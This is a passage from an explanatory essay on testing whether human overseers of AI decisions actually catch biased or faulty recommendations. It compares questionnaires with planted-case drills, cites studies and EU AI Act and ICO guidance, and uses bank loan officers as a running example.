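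Drills that plant discriminatory refusals need further limits. A bank must not let a planted refusal affect a real applicant, so it should use fictional applications or prevent the decision from taking effect. Immigrant officers might find a planted refusal based on nationality insulting, even after an explanation. Telling staff that drills will happen, but not when, would be fairer than complete secrecy and would still preserve some surprise. If failing a drill led straight to discipline, it would add to the fear of blame that already distorts decisions at work.

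#### Has anyone tried it?

No organisation appears to have published a trial of a reliance drill under that name. Hunter and colleagues only propose a trial, in which about 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, another would have AI assistance, and a third would have AI assistance plus one or two drill questions with feedback.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues comes close to testing a questionnaire against real decisions. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, but 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out completely unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at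 least one reply containing an error. The messages were fictitious, so the simulation was still a behavioural task and not a drill during ordinary work.

Airports already test human screeners on the job, using software that inserts images of guns, bombs and other threats into X-rays of real luggage. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

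Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but they may have recognised some as fakes. Loan officers could likewise learn to spot a planted refusal because it mentions nationality more conspicuously than a real one would.

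Planted cases can also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added trials with a T, followed by feedback. In a second experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. If lending works similarly, planted cases about nationality might do little to help loan officers notice biased use of postcodes.

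The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has suggested something similar. Its guidance, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" as one way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The exercise would involve deliberately misleading information, though the guidance doesn't clearly explain how.

### Testing oversight before counting on it

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argues that human oversight should count as a safeguard only where a test has shown that it works. He proposes compulsory tests for every high-risk use to check whether people can judge the quality of the software's recommendations and overrule bad ones. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the software would have produced alone.

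The Parliament Magazine published a similar proposal, also while the Act was a draft, that specified randomised trials. Walter would limit or prohibit human oversight that fails the test, while under the magazine's proposal a system should not go into use in its current form if overseers can't prevent its bias. The magazine's approach is safer for biased software because removing an ineffective overseer leaves the bias in place.

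Walter goes too far in claiming that the draft ignored human error, since it warned about "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", as quoted by Hunter and colleagues. But that warning doesn't show that overseers can resist this tendency. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates the Act's Article 14 into checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. A system could pass that check even if nobody ever used its override button. Gaube and colleagues say that human oversight needs, among other things, ways to evaluate effectiveness.

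### Comparing groups

Comparing groups is the least demanding use of questionnaire scores, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. The bank still needs evidence that the items work the same way in both groups and that the people who answered are typical of each. To conclude that one branch corrects more bias, it also needs evidence that branches with higher scores make more warranted overrides. A correlation between individual officers' scores and their warranted overrides doesn't guarantee this, since officers at one branch may feel more pressure to give the approved answer. Without such evidence, the bank can report only that officers at one branch say they are more willing to override than officers at another.

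### Evaluating training

A rise in stated intention after a course is weak evidence that behaviour will change if the course teaches the approved answer. Officers who have just heard that they should override biased refusals can repeat this on a questionnaire whether or not they would do it. The course may even use the same phrases as the questionnaire.

Suppose officers' average questionnaire score rises from 4.0 to 5.5 after a course. In test cases, they override 60% of biased recommendations, up from 40%, but also 30% of sound ones, up from 10%. Their d′, a signal-detection measure of how well they distinguish the two, falls from about 1.0 to 0.8. The officers are readier to override but slightly worse at choosing when, and the questionnaire would show only an improvement.

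People can also recognise bias without making better decisions. Walter describes an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people identify the bias but did not improve their average decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both.

Self-reports may also miss a change. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which 140 research professionals at Accenture wrote summaries from ChatGPT outputs, with a tool that added "speedbumps" to make users think more carefully. Fortune reports that participants' self-reported awareness of errors did not differ among the three versions of the tool, and infers that they overestimated their ability to spot errors. Equal self-reports can't show this unless they are compared with the errors participants actually found.

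A bank could get much better evidence by randomly choosing which officers take the course first. Some weeks later, both groups would decide the same unannounced mix of sound and biased cases. Some cases should involve a type of bias the course didn't cover, to show whether officers learnt more than one rule.

### Selecting individual overseers

Selecting overseers requires much stronger evidence, because an error in a single score can lose someone a job. The bank would need scores that stay consistent across scenarios and occasions, predict warranted overrides among real candidates, and don't put any group at an unfair disadvantage. The validation study must also use real selection conditions, because candidates have more reason than volunteers to choose the admirable answer.

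Even a statistically significant correlation may be too weak to justify selecting people by their questionnaire scores. If scores and warranted overrides follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2, about 56% of people in the top half on the questionnaire will also be in the top half on overrides, compared with 50% if people were chosen at random.

Watching candidates work with AI seems more promising, but these tests need validation too. Peh and colleagues, who work for the institute developing one such test commercially, report evidence for its scoring and passing standard. All of that evidence comes from simulations, and they still need to compare results with supervisors' judgements of real work. They also found that one task per skill was too few, because one careless mistake could fail an otherwise strong candidate.

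### Showing a regulator that oversight works

High questionnaire scores can't show a regulator that oversight works, because they only record what staff say they would do. The ICO gives a recruitment example in which a manager rejects one candidate with a single click because of a low automated score, but weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses. That manager could honestly score high on a questionnaire about challenging algorithms and still reject many candidates with a single click.

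A regulator needs evidence that reviewers have the authority, time and information to disagree, along with records of their overrides and the reasons for them. It also needs results from tests using recommendations already known to be biased or sound, and a comparison of outcomes with and without human review. A low questionnaire score may be more useful to a regulator than a high one, because if officers tell their own employer that they would let a biased refusal stand, the regulator has good reason to investigate.
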